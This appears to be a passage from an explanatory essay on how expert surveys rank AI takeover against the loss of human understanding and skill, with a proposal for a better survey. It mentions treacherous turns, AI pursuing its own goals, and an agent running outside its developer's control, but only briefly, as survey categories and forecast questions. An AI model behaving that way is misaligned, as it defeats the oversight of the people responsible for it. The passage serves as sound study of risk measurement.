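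The author later called much of the post's language "overly dramatic" and expressed only 30 per cent confidence in its specific claims, but kept the 70 per cent forecast. In March 2026 the author added that society could probably avoid the breakdown by adopting proposed AI tools for collective reasoning. A commenter doubted that people would stop trusting everything, and pointed out that they tend to be right about things that affect them directly, such as which side of the road to drive on. The author didn't claim in the post that the breakdown would be permanent. The forecast is one person's estimate of a vaguely defined event, and it doesn't measure the same thing as a takeover estimate.

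### Where risk lists put lost understanding

The 24 categories in the Delphi study come from the AI Risk Repository, a database in which Peter Slattery and colleagues at MIT sorted 1,725 risks from 74 earlier lists. They put loss of human agency and overreliance under "human–computer interaction", and AI that pursues its own goals under "AI system safety, failures and limitations". About three-quarters of the lists in the repository's first edition mentioned a system-safety risk, but only about two-fifths mentioned a human–computer interaction risk.

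Those proportions measure what people who write lists of risks discuss, not how likely or severe the risks are. System safety is also a broad group that includes ordinary malfunctions as well as takeover. At most, the proportions suggest that these writers have paid less attention to what happens to the people who use AI.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* sorts risks by cause into misuse, misalignment, and systemic risks that no single actor intends. It lists treacherous turns under misalignment, and puts epistemic erosion and enfeeblement under systemic risks that accumulate, along with mass unemployment and the concentration of power. Loss of purpose appears separately as an "ikigai risk", named after a Japanese word for what makes life worth living. In such a future, people are safe and comfortable, but machines do everything meaningful better than people can. This is close to what Eisikovits and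 Mudd fear, and the paper distinguishes it from extinction.

Neither classification ranks the two risks, but each affects who seems responsible. Designers might fix enfeeblement by building better assistants if it is a problem of human–computer interaction, but better assistants may not help if it is systemic, because competition would still push firms and workers to delegate. The same decline in skill could have both causes.

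### How question wording changes the order

Small changes in wording can greatly change researchers' answers. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. When asked about automating every occupation, they gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is largely a bundle of tasks, so a gap of 69 years is hard to justify.

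The answers about extinction are similarly inconsistent. The median estimate was 5 per cent when researchers considered any way AI could cause extinction or permanent disempowerment, but 10 per cent when the question specified human inability to control AI. The second figure should not be higher, because it covers only one of the possible causes. Different people answered each version, so nobody contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may make an outcome easier to imagine. Takeover could therefore rank first in a survey just because it was described more vividly than a loss of understanding.

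Dividing a risk into several categories can push it down a ranking. When the Delphi experts named their three greatest concerns, 26.8 per cent included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice, 22.1 per cent included disinformation and influence, and 21.6 per cent included loss of consensus reality. The share who named at least one of the last two could be anywhere from 22.1 per cent, if everyone who chose loss of consensus reality also chose disinformation, to 43.7 per cent, if nobody chose both. A single category for damage to shared knowledge might therefore have come first, although merging other categories would change the order too.

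People can also agree with statements that seem to conflict. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. About 77 per cent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 per cent agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If everyone rated both statements, at least 20 per cent agreed with both. Holding both views is reasonable, since a danger can deserve concern and still be exaggerated, but a journalist could report either figure alone as what experts think.

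Field found that experts' beliefs fell into two clusters. One group regarded AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the other expected advanced systems to develop drives of their own. The first group knew less about AI safety. About 63 per cent of all respondents had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or knew only its name. The term refers to Bostrom's point that systems with different final goals would tend to pursue similar intermediate ones. According to the abstract, only 21 per cent had heard of the term, but the survey's own figures show that at least 37 per cent knew something about it.

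The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. Learning the arguments may make people more concerned, or concerned people may be more likely to read them. The survey included only about ten safety researchers, most recruited through a safety fellowship. It also had no statement about people losing skills, so it can't show how experts would rank that danger. Dennett held something like the tool view, and it made him fear the loss of human skill more.

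### A direct comparison

A better survey would define both outcomes with the same precision and over the same period. It might ask how likely each is to have happened by 2100, with no realistic way for people to reverse it. Most existing surveys don't ask whether the outcome would be permanent.

Respondents would then have to divide 100 per cent among outcomes that cannot overlap. One person's answers might look like this, with invented numbers:

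| Outcome by 2100 | Probability |
|---|---|
| Takeover without a permanent loss of sense-making | 3% |
| Permanent loss of sense-making without a takeover | 2% |
| Permanent loss first, which makes a takeover possible | 3% |
| Takeover first, which then destroys human sense-making | 1% |
| Neither | 91% |

The three rows that include takeover add up to 7 per cent and the three that include permanent loss add up to 6, so this person would put takeover first in a simple ranking. But preventing every takeover would remove only 4 percentage points of risk, because in the third row people would still have permanently lost their understanding. Preventing the loss of sense-making would remove 5 points, from the second and third rows. The survey would therefore need to ask which came first, as well as how likely each outcome is.

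Researchers should ask separately how likely a serious but reversible decline is, and how many such declines would become permanent. The comparison in the last section depended on the second number. Researchers could also show half of the respondents a single category for lost sense-making and the other half separate categories for skill, opacity, shared knowledge and information. If the two groups' totals differed greatly, the wording would account for part of the result.

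AI researchers know a lot about what machines may be able to do, but they have no special knowledge of how people lose and recover skills. The panel should therefore also include psychologists, teachers, people who run power grids or hospitals, and forecasters with a good record. The researchers should report each group's answers separately, because an overall average would depend on how many people they recruited from each group.

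Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon enough to learn from it, so the same people should also answer questions with nearer deadlines. They could estimate whether doctors who stop using AI will regain their earlier detection rates within a year, or whether an AI agent will keep running outside its developer's control for more than a month before 2030. Readers would then have some reason to give more weight to the long-range forecasts of those who did well, although those forecasts would not necessarily be right.
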